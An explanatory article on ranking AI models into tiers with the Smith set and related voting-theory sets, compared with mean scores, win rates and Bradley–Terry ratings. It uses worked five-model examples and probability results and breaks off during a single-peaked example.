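# Ranking AI models in tiers when head-to-head results form cycles: the Smith set compared with a single aggregate score

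## How evaluation results become a leaderboard, and what the Smith set is

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by how well they perform. Whoever runs it starts with a table of test results, or with many votes by people who compared two models' answers, and has to choose a rule for turning these into an order. Most leaderboards give each model one number and sort by it. This always produces an order, even when the head-to-head results don't contain one. For example, model A may do better than model B on most tasks, B better than C on most tasks, and C better than A on most tasks.

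In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities of voters can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, even if no single voter has circular preferences. One response is the Smith set, which keeps the candidates in such a cycle together as a joint top group instead of ranking them. It is named after the mathematician John H. Smith, who published on the underlying condition in 1973. Repeating the step on the remaining candidates gives a second group, then a third. Applied to AI models, this produces a tiered leaderboard. Whether the tiers represent the results more faithfully than a single score depends on how each rule works and on what counts as faithful.

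### From a score table to an order

A leaderboard usually starts from a score table, with one row per model, one column per task, and the model's result in each cell. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) presents one for HELM, Stanford University's test suite for language models. It covers 31 models and nine kinds of task, including school mathematics, medical licensing exams and translation. No model came first on every task. GPT-4 led in legal reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo in medicine, and Yi 34B, a much smaller model, in answering questions about stories.

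A smaller table with invented numbers makes the rules easy to check by hand. Five models take three tasks, each scored out of 100.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 58% |
| B | 80 | 90 | 60 | 76.7 | 67% |
| C | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80.0 | 75% |
| D | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70.0 | 50% |
| E | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 0% |

An aggregate score is one number computed from a model's whole row. The simplest is the mean, which here gives the order C, B, A, D, E. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (2025) reports mean scores of this kind.

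Averaging treats ten points on one task as equal to ten points on another. If the organizers of task 1 had awarded two points per correct answer instead of one, A, B and C would tie at 310 points each with the same answers. With three points per correct answer, the order would be A, B, C. The cells of HELM Lite held different units, including the share of exact matches and a measure of overlap with reference translations, and Liang and colleagues considered averaging them "dubious semantically".

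They instead reported the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. A beats all four rivals on task 1, one on task 2 and two on task 3, which makes 7 wins out of a possible 12. Changing the points per answer on task 1 doesn't change that figure. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues note in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) that it ranks models exactly as the mean win rate does. In the example, the Borda points are 9 for C, 8 for B, 7 for A, 6 for D and none for E, the same order as with the mean.

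The mean win rate has drawbacks too. Liang and colleagues conceded that it has no meaning in isolation, because it depends on which other models are in the table. *InstructEval* (2023), a comparison of methods for choosing instructions for language models, points out that the mean win rate also discards the size of every difference in score. If E had scored 59 on each task instead of 30, it would still beat no other model and its mean win rate would still be zero.

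Many leaderboards have no score table at all, only a record of contests between two models. On Arena (formerly LMArena), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Raw win shares would be misleading there, since some models meet harder opponents than others. Arena's *FAQ* names the remedy, the Bradley–Terry model. It is a statistical model that gives each AI model *i* one strength θ*ᵢ* and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths:

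$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard, prints one rating and one confidence interval per model. For one public set of votes, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124, with an interval of 1118 to 1131. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). On the similar scale of *RSI Arena* (2026), a lead of 100 points means the higher model should win 64% of the votes between the two if their answers do not differ in style.

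The same procedure can be applied to the five-model table by treating each task as one contest between each pair of models. E loses all twelve of its contests, so its best-fitting strength is minus infinity. Practitioners avoid this by penalizing extreme values, as *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) does in its regularized fit to votes from people who play two browser games built by rival coding agents and choose the better one. On the Elo scale, centered on 1000, the other four models score about 1092 for C, 1030 for B, 970 for A and 908 for D. This is the same order as before, because at the best fit each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, so when every pair meets equally often, a model with more wins gets a higher strength.

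The fit predicts the wrong winner in two pairings. It gives B a 59% chance of beating A on a task, although A beat B on two tasks of three, and it gives C a 59% chance of beating B, although B beat C on two of three. More data of the same kind would not help. If A's strength exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's must exceed C's, so no choice of strengths can reproduce a loop.

### Pairwise majority and the Smith set

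Pairwise majority compares the models two at a time. A beats B if A does better on more tasks than B does. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that this method uses the same comparisons as the mean win rate but combines them in a different order. Pairwise majority adds up the tasks separately for each pair and never combines a model's results against different rivals into one number. Whether A beats B therefore depends only on the rows of A and B.

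Each cell below gives the number of tasks, out of three, on which the model in the row outscores the model in the column.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | B, E |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 3 | C, D, E |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | A, D, E |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 3 | A, E |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two tasks to one. A loop of majority wins like this is called a cycle. The table contains two more cycles. In one, A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. The other runs through all four models. No model here is a Condorcet winner, meaning a model that beats every other model.

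The Smith set, also known as the top cycle, is the smallest non-empty group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. It always exists, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) stresses. The full set of models meets the condition because no model is outside it, so there must be a smallest group that meets it. If there is a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model, the Smith set contains only that model.

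The search for the set starts with a model that has the most pairwise wins (counting a tie as half a win), since such a model always belongs. It then adds every model that beats or ties with a member, and repeats this until there are no more to add. Starting from B, the search adds A, which beats B, and then C and D, which both beat A. E beats no other model, so the search stops at {A, B, C, D}. The smaller group {A, B, C} fails the condition because D, which is outside it, beats A.

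Removing the Smith set, then finding the Smith set of the remaining models, and repeating until none are left gives the Smith tiers. In the example, only E remains after the first removal, so the tiers are {A, B, C, D} and {E}. *Condorcet ranking*, a page on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, calls this kind of order, with the members of each group tied, a generalized Smith ranking. If the head-to-head record has no cycles and no ties, each tier holds one model and the tiers form an ordinary ranking.

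Models in the Smith set may lose to one another, but each beats every model outside the set. Informal accounts often describe the set as the models that no other model beats on a majority of tasks, which is a different group. In the example, that group is empty because A loses to C and D, B loses to A, C loses to B, D loses to B and C, and E loses to every other model. Without ties, one of any two models beats the other, so the unbeaten group contains only the Condorcet winner, or nothing if there isn't one.

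D's place in the top tier looks odd because C outscores it by ten points on every task. A model that loses to a single rival on every task is called dominated. D is in the top tier only because it beats A. Electowiki has an election example with the same three orderings of four candidates, and describes a variant that respects unanimous preferences and puts D in its own tier below the other three. The uncovered set, a stricter alternative to the Smith set, also excludes D.

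### What can act as a voter

In an election the voters are people, but the definitions work with anything that places one model above another. Several things can do this in AI evaluation, and the choice among them deserves more attention than it usually gets because it can determine whether a cycle exists.

Tasks are the voters in the example, but whole benchmarks can also be voters. For example, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models pair by pair on scores that others have published.

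Gordienko and colleagues treated different metrics for one task as voters. They ranked three models on a formal logic test from HELM by accuracy, response time and output length, with shorter output counted as better. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, but it reflects a trade-off between quality and economy. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 was well ahead, with 65% against 49% for Qwen1.5 and 40% for GPT-3.5. Scoring rules can also be treated as voters. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) scored four models under 45 variants of the scoring rules and found no cycle; Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three.

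A language model can also act as a judge, deciding which of two answers is better. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) uses one to compare translations between Japanese and English. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) counts both a judge's comparison and a person's as votes, and the mathematics is the same for both.

Each task in a score table ranks all the models consistently, so a cycle can arise only from combining tasks. On Arena, each person's vote compares just two models on one prompt. The people who compared A with B may differ in language and taste from those who compared B with C, so a cycle may reflect only who voted on which pair. Moondra and colleagues' data did not identify the voters, so they treated each vote as coming from a separate user. They found that Grok-4, among the top five of 52 models overall, came last on votes in the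 Afro-Asiatic languages.

Finally, each single prompt or question can be a voter. Suppose every task consists of 100 questions that a model gets right or wrong, and B answers 230 correctly in total while A answers 220. Questions that both get right or both get wrong favor neither model, so B's ten-question lead must come from the rest, and B now beats A. With right-or-wrong questions as voters, pairwise majority always follows the total number of correct answers, which makes a cycle impossible. C becomes the Condorcet winner, and the tiers become C, B, A, D, E, with one model each. The same answers produced a four-model top tier when tasks were the voters, so Smith tiers mean little unless whoever publishes them defends the choice of voters.

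### Five tests of an honest ranking

There is no settled definition of an "honest" leaderboard. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, doubted that any way of combining results could suit every preference or circumstance. Comparing tiers with scores still requires a standard. The one used from here on has five tests, and a ranking can pass some while failing others.

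A ranking should not contradict the pairwise results. The order C, B, A, D, E contradicts three of its ten pairs, since B beats C, A beats B and D beats A. Every complete order of these models contradicts at least one result. The best one, B, C, D, A, E, still places B above A. The Smith tiers order only the four pairs that include E, and the results for those pairs are the same on all three tasks.

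A leaderboard that put every model into one tier would pass that test but give readers no information, so a ranking should also not hide large differences. The tiers do poorly on this second test. C and D share a tier although C is ahead by ten points on every task, and the tiers would be the same if E had scored 59 on every task instead of 30. The mean shows that E is far behind, but A's mean of 73.3 doesn't show that A is the best model on task 1.

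Adding an irrelevant model should not change the order of the others. Suppose the maker of B enters F, a weaker version of B that scores 75, 85 and 10. B outscores F on all three tasks, but C outscores F on only one. B's mean win rate rises to 73% and C's falls to 67%, so B takes first place from C although neither model has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found a real case on HELM's test of world history, where they averaged each model's ranks on accuracy, time and length. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already there, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a model doesn't change the others' mean scores or pairwise results. It can still change their tiers, because the new model can complete a cycle that links models from separate tiers. Arrow's theorem limits what any rule for combining rankings can guarantee.

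A ranking should also reflect sampling error. With 100 questions per task, A's lead of 90 to 80 on task 1 has a standard error of about 5 points if the two results are independent. A beats B only because it wins both task 1 and task 3, each by ten points. If sampling error reversed either result, B would beat A. A list of tiers alone doesn't show this uncertainty, whereas Arena now prints a rank spread beside each model, the range of ranks it could hold given the confidence intervals of all scores.

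Finally, a ranking should be hard to manipulate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on one leaderboard may lead developers to fit their models to it without meaningfully improving them. In the example, A's developer could manipulate the ranking by working on task 3 alone. Raising A's score there from 70 to 91 would make A the Condorcet winner, split the two tiers into five, and put A first on both mean score and mean win rate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* counts how many more tasks a model would have to win against each rival. By that count, A needs to win one more task against C and one more against D, and the higher score on task 3 would achieve both.

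## What the mathematics guarantees about Smith tiers

Smith tiers always pass the first of the five tests, because they never place a model above another model that beats it. They are also the finest tiers with this property, so splitting a Smith tier further means overruling at least one pairwise result. However, two models can share a tier even if one loses to the other on every task, and adding a single model can merge several tiers into one.

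### Existence, uniqueness and the algorithm

A winning group is a group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. The full list of models is a winning group, since no model is outside it. Of any two winning groups, one always contains the other. Otherwise, some model X would be only in the first group and some model Y only in the second. X would beat Y because Y is outside X's group, and Y would beat X for the same reason, which is impossible. The winning groups are therefore nested, and exactly one of them, the Smith set, is the smallest. *Tournament Solutions*, a survey by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein of rules for choosing winners from pairwise results, gives this nesting as one of several equivalent definitions.

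The five-model example has two winning groups, {A, B, C, D} and the full list. Each Smith tier consists of the models that one winning group adds to the next smaller one, so the tiers are {A, B, C, D} and {E}. No finer tiers can have every model beat all the models in the tiers below it. In any tiers with that property, the top tier is a winning group, and so are the top two tiers together, the top three, and so on. Each boundary between tiers therefore separates a winning group from the models below it, and the Smith tiers already include every such boundary.

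Smith tiers always exist, but they may not be informative, because the mathematics allows every model to land in the same tier. As Brandt and colleagues explain, McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of pairwise wins and ties can come from some set of rankings, and that *m*(*m* − 1) rankings are enough for *m* models. If each task ranks the models, any pattern among five models can be produced with at most 20 tasks.

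The tiers come from the majority graph, which has a point for each model and, for each pair, an arrow from the winner to the loser. Models that can reach one another along the arrows belong to the same tier. Computer scientists call these groups strongly connected components. In the example, the arrows lead from A to B, from B to C, from C to D and from D back to A, so these four models form one component. E forms its own component because no arrow leaves it.

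All the arrows between two components point the same way. If arrows pointed both ways, a path would lead from one component to the other and back, making them a single component. The components can therefore be ranked from top to bottom, and these ranked components are the Smith tiers. *Tournaments in COMSOC* (Suksompong, 2024) names two standard methods for finding them, Tarjan's algorithm and Kosaraju's. Both take time proportional to the square of the number of models, which is fast enough for any leaderboard.

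There is a shortcut for small tables. Let *n* be the number of models. Each member of a winning group of size *k* beats all *n* − *k* outsiders, while an outsider can beat at most *n* − *k* − 1 models. The winning group must therefore consist of the *k* models with the most wins. So sort the models by the number of rivals they beat, counting a tie as half a win, and write *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for these numbers. A tier ends after the *k*th model exactly when

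$$w_1+\dots+w_k = k(n-k)+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the most wins that *k* models can have in total, counting a win over every outsider and one win for each pair among themselves. In the example, the models have 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0 wins. The running totals are 3, 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the maximums are 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10. They match after the fourth and fifth models, which gives the two tiers again. The boundaries depend only on how many rivals each model beats. Ranking by that number, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, never contradicts the Smith tiers.

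### Ties and the Schwartz set

With an even number of tasks, two models can tie by each winning half. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Extending Tournament Solutions*, point out that ties are especially likely when there are few voters. Here the voters are tasks, and many benchmarks have only a handful. A member of the Smith set must beat every outsider, so any model that ties with a member must also be in the set. In the majority graph, a tie is drawn as two arrows, one in each direction.

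Suppose the organizers in the example add a fourth task, on which the models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E. A now beats B by three tasks to one, and B beats C and D by the same margin. C beats D on all four tasks. A ties with C and D, winning two tasks against each. No model now beats A, yet the Smith set is still {A, B, C, D}. C and D belong because A doesn't beat them, and B belongs because it beats both of them.

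The Schwartz set, which the political theorist Thomas Schwartz proposed, counts only outright wins. A model X belongs to the set if X has a chain of wins to every model that has a chain of wins to X. In the four-task example, no model beats A, and A has a chain of wins to every other model, so the Schwartz set contains only A. Repeating the step on the remaining models puts B, C, D and E in separate tiers. The extra task therefore produces a complete order under the Schwartz set, although it leaves the Smith tiers unchanged.

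Brandt and colleagues prove that the Smith set contains exactly the models that would be in the top tier under at least one way of breaking the ties. If A won its ties with C and D, it would be the Condorcet winner. If C and D won them, all four models would be back in a cycle. The Smith set therefore contains all four. The Schwartz set can also change when a model outside it is removed. If B is removed from the four-task table, no remaining model beats C, so C joins A in the Schwartz set, even though B was never in it. The Smith set is the safer choice for a leaderboard on which models come and go, though its tiers are larger.

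### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about all rules that turn several rankings of the same alternatives into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions. With tasks as the voters, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
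- Weak Pareto: a model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the order.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Arrow proved that with at least three alternatives and at least two voters, no rule meets all five.

The mean win rate violates independence, which is why F, the weaker version of B, could move B ahead of C even though neither B nor C changed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

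Pairwise majority satisfies independence because the result for A and B uses only the rows of A and B, but it violates social ordering because it can produce a cycle.

Smith tiers avoid the cycle by treating models in the same tier as tied. A social ordering allows ties, so by Arrow's theorem the tiers must fail some other condition. They violate weak Pareto, because C and D share a tier although C beats D on every task. They also violate independence, because A would rank above B if they were the only models, but adding C and D makes them tie even though no result between A and B has changed.

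Maskin (2024), however, argues in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* that Arrow's independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that a suitable change to it removes the impossibility. Smith tiers and mean win rate can put different models first. For example, four models might finish in the order P, Q, R, S on two tasks and Q, R, S, P on a third. P beats each rival on two of the three tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only model in the top Smith tier. But Q has the higher mean win rate, 78% against 67%, because P came last on the third task.

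On that task R and S finished between Q and P, which widens Q's lead in the mean win rate. Without them, P has the higher mean win rate. On a leaderboard where developers choose what to submit, the number of models between two others is poor evidence of how far apart they are, although a defender of the Borda count can call it reasonable evidence of the size of a gap that rankings don't show directly. R and S are worse than Q on every task, so they could easily be weaker versions of Q that its developer entered to widen its lead.

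Gordienko and colleagues instead drop the unrestricted domain condition, since real results may have enough structure to prevent cycles. Suppose the models can be placed in a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each task has one best position and performance falls on both sides of it. Voting theorists call such rankings single-peaked. With an odd number of tasks and no tied scores, pairwise majority then ranks the models without cycles or ties, so every Smith tier holds one model. The five-model table can't have this structure. In a single-peaked line, the middle one of any three models is never the worst of the three, but each of A, B and C is the worst of the three on some task (C on task 1, A on task 2 and B on task 3).

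Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the mean of raw scores, because it covers only rules that use rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow made this restriction because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Benchmark scores are measurements, so we can at least add them. Their mean always gives an order, respects unanimous results, and compares two models using only their own scores.

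Using the mean requires assuming that a one-point difference is worth the same on every task. The zero points don't have to match, because adding 20 points to every score on task 1 raises all the means equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Doubling the scores on task 1, however, can change the ranking. The assumption makes little sense for some criteria. Gordienko and colleagues give the example of interpretability, where a rating may show which model is better but not by how much.

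Rescaling each task so that the worst model present gets 0 and the best gets 1 can make the averages depend on other models again. In the five-model table, C then averages 0.83 and B 0.78. Adding a model that scores 75, 85 and 0 on the three tasks widens the range on task 3, which shrinks C's lead over B there and leaves both models averaging 0.83.

### What a new model does to the tiers

If a new model N loses to every member of the top tier, that tier doesn't change. Its members still beat every model outside it, and the chains of wins connecting its members remain.

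A new model N enters the top tier if it beats even one member of the current top tier. That member has a chain of wins to every other model in its tier and below, so N has a chain of wins to every other model. Any model with a chain of wins to N is then in the top tier too. For example, if tier 4 is the lowest tier containing a model that beats N, every model in tiers 1 to 4 has a chain of wins to that model and therefore to N, so all four tiers merge into one that includes N. If no model beats N, it forms a new top tier by itself.

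The same reasoning applies to lower tiers. N merges all the tiers from the highest one in which it beats a model to the lowest one in which a model beats it. If N loses to every model above some boundary and beats every model below, it forms a new tier there.

Adding a model can therefore tie two models that were ranked apart, but it can never reverse their order or split a tier. This is an advantage over the mean win rate, under which B moves ahead of C when the maker of B enters F. Under Smith tiers, F joins the top tier because it loses to A and B but beats C, D and E, and nothing else changes.

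Merging can still put very unequal models in the same tier. Suppose we add two specialized models to the original table: G, which scores 100, 20 and 20, and H, which scores 95, 10 and 95. G loses to all five original models, so without H it would form a third tier below E. H beats all five by two tasks to one but loses to G by the same margin. H therefore enters the top tier, G joins because it beats H, and the original five all belong there because they beat G. All seven models now share one tier, including E, which C beats by at least 40 points on every task.

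That merger depends on G's five-point lead over H on task 1. If G had scored 94 there instead of 100, H would have beaten G, and there would have been four tiers instead of one: {H}, {A, B, C, D}, {E} and {G}.

If X beats Y on every task, any model that loses to Y on most tasks also loses to X on most tasks. So if there are no ties, adding one model can't merge two tiers when every model in the upper tier beats every model in the lower one on every task. E joined the others only because G and H were both present.

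A changed result between two existing models can have a similar effect. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) measures how secure a winner's place is by the smallest number of reversed pairwise results that would remove it. In the five-model example, that number is one for every member of the top tier. If C beat B, C would be the Condorcet winner, and A, B and D would drop out. If B beat A, B would be the Condorcet winner, and C would drop out. The paper proposes using these counts to distinguish between models in a large winning set, but here all four have the same count.

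### Dominated models and lost margins

The most obvious objection to the Smith set is that it puts D in the top tier. Four results guarantee D's place there, whatever happened in the other six pairings: D beats A, A beats B, B beats C, and D beats E. Two of these results don't involve D, and D's loss to C on every task makes no difference. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, prove that the smallest set of results that guarantees a model's place in the top tier always contains one fewer result than there are models.

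One defense of the shared tier is that it means only that D beats every model below the tier, and implies nothing about how close D is to C. Moving D below A would also contradict D's win over A on two of the three tasks. This defense is only partly convincing, because most leaderboard readers will take a shared tier as a sign that the models are about equally good, and no one who had seen the table would choose D over C.

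Smith tiers also ignore margins, so a win by two tasks to one counts the same as a win on all three. A Bradley–Terry rating doesn't separate the models in a symmetric cycle either. Among A, B and C alone, each model wins three of its six contests, so the best-fitting strengths are equal. The predicted chance of winning is therefore 50% in every pairing, although the winner of each pairing took two tasks of three.

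The fit to the full table put C above B and B above A solely because of their results against D, which C beat on three tasks, B on two and A on one. All three had the same record against E. Trusting that order means ranking the members of a cycle by how they did against a fourth model. Smith tiers rank the three equally. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which grades firms, provides a precedent. Under a range of settings for its method, firms in the Smith set get equal grades when no ordering among them is possible.

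This defense fails when the margins in the cycle are very uneven. Suppose models A, B and C take 100 tasks. They finish in the order C, A, B on 49 tasks, B, C, A on another 49, and A, B, C on the last two. A beats B by 51 tasks to 49, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 98 to 2, so all three share a Smith tier. Their mean win rates are 73.5% for C, 50% for B and 26.5% for A, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order. Both scores show the large gap between C and A, which the tier hides. They contradict only A's win over B and B's win over C, and reversing either result on a single task would have made it a tie.

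### The uncovered set and the bipartisan set

Two smaller groups inside the Smith set address the problem of dominated models. One is the uncovered set, which contains the models that no rival covers. In a table without ties, model X covers model Y if X beats every model that Y beats. In the example, C covers D because it beats A and E, the only models D beats. Every other model covers E, because E has no wins. No rival can cover A, because only A beats B, and no rival can cover B, because only B beats C. For the same reason, only B could cover C, but C beats A and B doesn't. The uncovered set is therefore {A, B, C}.

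Brill and colleagues equivalently define a model as uncovered if it can reach every other model through a chain of at most two wins. A is uncovered because it beats B, and B beats C and D. D needs three wins to reach C, by way of A and B, so it is not uncovered. D is still in the Smith set, which allows chains of any length.

The uncovered set never contains a dominated model. If X beats Y on every task, X also beats every model that Y beats on most tasks, so X covers Y. Brandt and colleagues report a stronger result: any rule that uses only who beats whom, and never selects a dominated model, must select from the uncovered set. Contet and colleagues describe a variant that accounts for margins, in which X covers Y only if, against every model, X wins at least as many tasks as Y does. This variant also gives {A, B, C} in the example and still keeps all three models in the lopsided cycle.

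The bipartisan set comes from a lottery. Suppose someone picks a model at random, with fixed probabilities, and compares it with a rival. Write *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *x* beats *y*, −1 if *y* beats *x*, and 0 if they are the same model. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities *p* that no rival beats on average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,g(x,y)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every model } y$$

Without ties, exactly one such lottery exists, and the models it gives positive probability form the bipartisan set. In the example, A, B and C each get a probability of one third.

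| Rival | Result for A | Result for B | Result for C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| E | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

No average is negative, so the bipartisan set is {A, B, C} too. It is always a subset of the uncovered set and can be smaller.

Brandt and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as strengths. In the lopsided cycle, for example, a maximal lottery calculated from margins instead of plain wins and losses gives B a probability of 96% and A and C 2% each, even though C has by far the highest mean win rate. C loses narrowly to B, and B's win rate against each rival is close to 50%.

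The uncovered set and the bipartisan set also differ in how they react when models leave. In a five-model example from Brandt and colleagues, one model, here called K, beats another, L. L is uncovered only because it beats a third model, Z, which beats K. Z is outside the uncovered set, but if it withdraws, K covers L and L drops out of the set. The bipartisan set excludes L from the start and doesn't change when Z leaves. The Smith set and the bipartisan set both have this kind of stability, and *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) proves that no rule that has it is more selective than the bipartisan set.

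Either set can replace the Smith set in building tiers. In the example, both give {A, B, C}, then {D}, then {E}. These tiers respect C's unanimous win over D, but they place A above D although D beats A. They also depend on whether the sorting starts from the top or the bottom. Applying the same rule with wins and losses swapped finds the weakest group first. E is again last, but the next group up is {A, B, D}, which leaves C alone at the top instead of level with A and B. Smith tiers are the same from either end, because whenever a group beats every outsider, the outsiders form a group that loses to every model in the first group.

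## How large the top tier gets, in theory

Smith tiers can range from an ordinary ranking, with one model per tier, to a single tier that holds every model. Which is more likely depends on how much the rankings from different voters, usually tasks, have in common. With many models and unrelated rankings, the top tier nearly always holds every model, but cycles can't occur if the rankings share certain simple structures.

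### When every voter ranks at random

Voting theorists assume "impartial culture" when they treat each voter as picking a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. If tasks take the place of voters, three tasks and three models give 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if the three tasks produce the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one each, or the reverse of all three. This happens in 12 of the combinations, so there is a 1 in 18 chance that the top tier holds all three models. Otherwise it holds one.

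Longer lists behave very differently. Colin Bell proved in 1981 that, with many voters, the chance that the Smith set contains every alternative tends to one as the number of alternatives grows. Many benchmarks have few tasks and many models, however. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, settled the case of a fixed odd number of voters. For 2ℓ − 1 voters and *n* models, they proved that the chance of a top tier with a fixed number *s* of models falls like

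$$n^{-s(\ell-1)/\ell}$$

The formula covers sizes from three upward. Lisa Sauermann had proved in 2022 that it also holds for a single Condorcet winner. A top tier of two can't occur with an odd number of voters, because one model would beat the other and so be a Condorcet winner. The table gives the rates for three and five voters, without constant factors.

| Models in the top tier | Chance with three voters | Chance with five voters |
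|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| 3 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-2}$ |
| 4 | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-8/3}$ |
| All *n* | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |

With three voters, the constant for a Condorcet winner is about 2.8, so the chance that one exists is about 3% with 10,000 models and roughly a quarter with 100 models.

A rough calculation shows where these powers come from. Suppose each of three voters gives each of 10,000 models a random score between 0 and 1, then ranks the models by score. A model that scores above 0.99 with all three voters loses, on average, to fewer than one rival, so it has a fair chance of beating them all. Any given model has a one-in-a-million chance of such scores, so the expected number among 10,000 models is 0.01, which is one over the square root of 10,000. A top tier of three requires three such models, so the chance of one is around 0.01 cubed.

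A top tier containing half the models is much less likely still. On a list of 100, each of the top 50 models would have to beat each of the bottom 50, which is 2,500 pairwise results. With three voters, this is most likely to happen when every model in the top half scores above 0.36 with all three voters and every model in the bottom half scores below 0.36 with at least two. A random model has a 26% chance of meeting the condition for the top half and a 30% chance of meeting the one for the bottom half, and all *n* models have to meet the condition for their half. There are almost 2*ⁿ* ways to divide the models into halves, but that is too few to offset these low odds. Berchenko and Liu's bounds imply that the chance shrinks roughly like 0.56*ⁿ*.

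That puts every model in the top tier. The main exceptions are lists with a Condorcet winner and lists with one model that loses to all the others. These are equally likely, since reversing every ranking turns one into the other. With three voters, the top tier holds the whole list only about half the time for 100 models, but about 94% of the time for 10,000.

These theorems predict real leaderboards poorly because they assume random rankings, under which no model is better than any other. A single tier is arguably the right answer in that case, and the complete order from a mean win rate is noise. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman argued in 2003 that random rankings, an assumption known as impartial culture, are close to a worst case for cycles. They showed that, with three candidates and very many voters, any departure from impartial culture makes cycles less likely unless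 the population's preferences already contain a cycle.

### When some models are stronger

A list can collapse into one tier even if its models clearly differ in strength. Suppose the models have a true order, and in each pair the weaker one wins with a small probability *p*, independently of all other pairs. For the top tier to include everyone, the strongest model has to lose at least once and the weakest has to win at least once. On a long list, that is nearly always enough. If *p* = *c*/*n*, the chance of a single tier approaches

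$$(1-e^{-c})^2$$

With 100 models, upsets in 1% of pairs give a chance of about 40%, and upsets in 5% of pairs give almost 99%.

*Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (Saile and Suksompong, 2018) extends this result to upset probabilities that differ from pair to pair. The top tier still tends to include every model if the smallest of these probabilities shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. The uncovered set, which is more selective, tends to include every model only if upsets are more common, with a threshold proportional to √(log *n* / *n*).

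They also simulated a more realistic case, in which the stronger model's chance of winning rises steadily with the gap between the two in the true order. Even when the strongest model was certain to beat the weakest, the top tier of a long list almost always included every model, because such a list has many neighboring models that are close to evenly matched. With 20 models, the strongest has a 0.4% chance of beating all 19 others.

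More voters help here, unlike when rankings are random. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of ranking any given pair the wrong way round. A majority of three voters is then wrong on 2.8% of pairs, and a majority of nine on 0.09%. By the formula above, the chance that 100 models all end up in a single tier is almost 90% with three voters and under 1% with nine.

These calculations assume that each pair's result is independent of the others. That assumption is reasonable for errors in separate contests between two models, but poor for a score table. Each task in the table scores every model once, so a model that does unusually well on a task gains against all its rivals at once.

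### Rankings that rule out cycles

Tasks that test related abilities should rank models in related ways. Gordienko and colleagues examined three kinds of structure that prevent majority cycles and found each more often in real benchmark results than in comparable random rankings.

One is the single-peaked structure, a line of models along which each voter's ranking falls away on both sides of its favorite. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's questions on human aging, with three metrics as voters:

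- Accuracy: GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5
- Speed: GPT-3.5, GPT-4-0613, GPT-4-1106
- Short output: GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106

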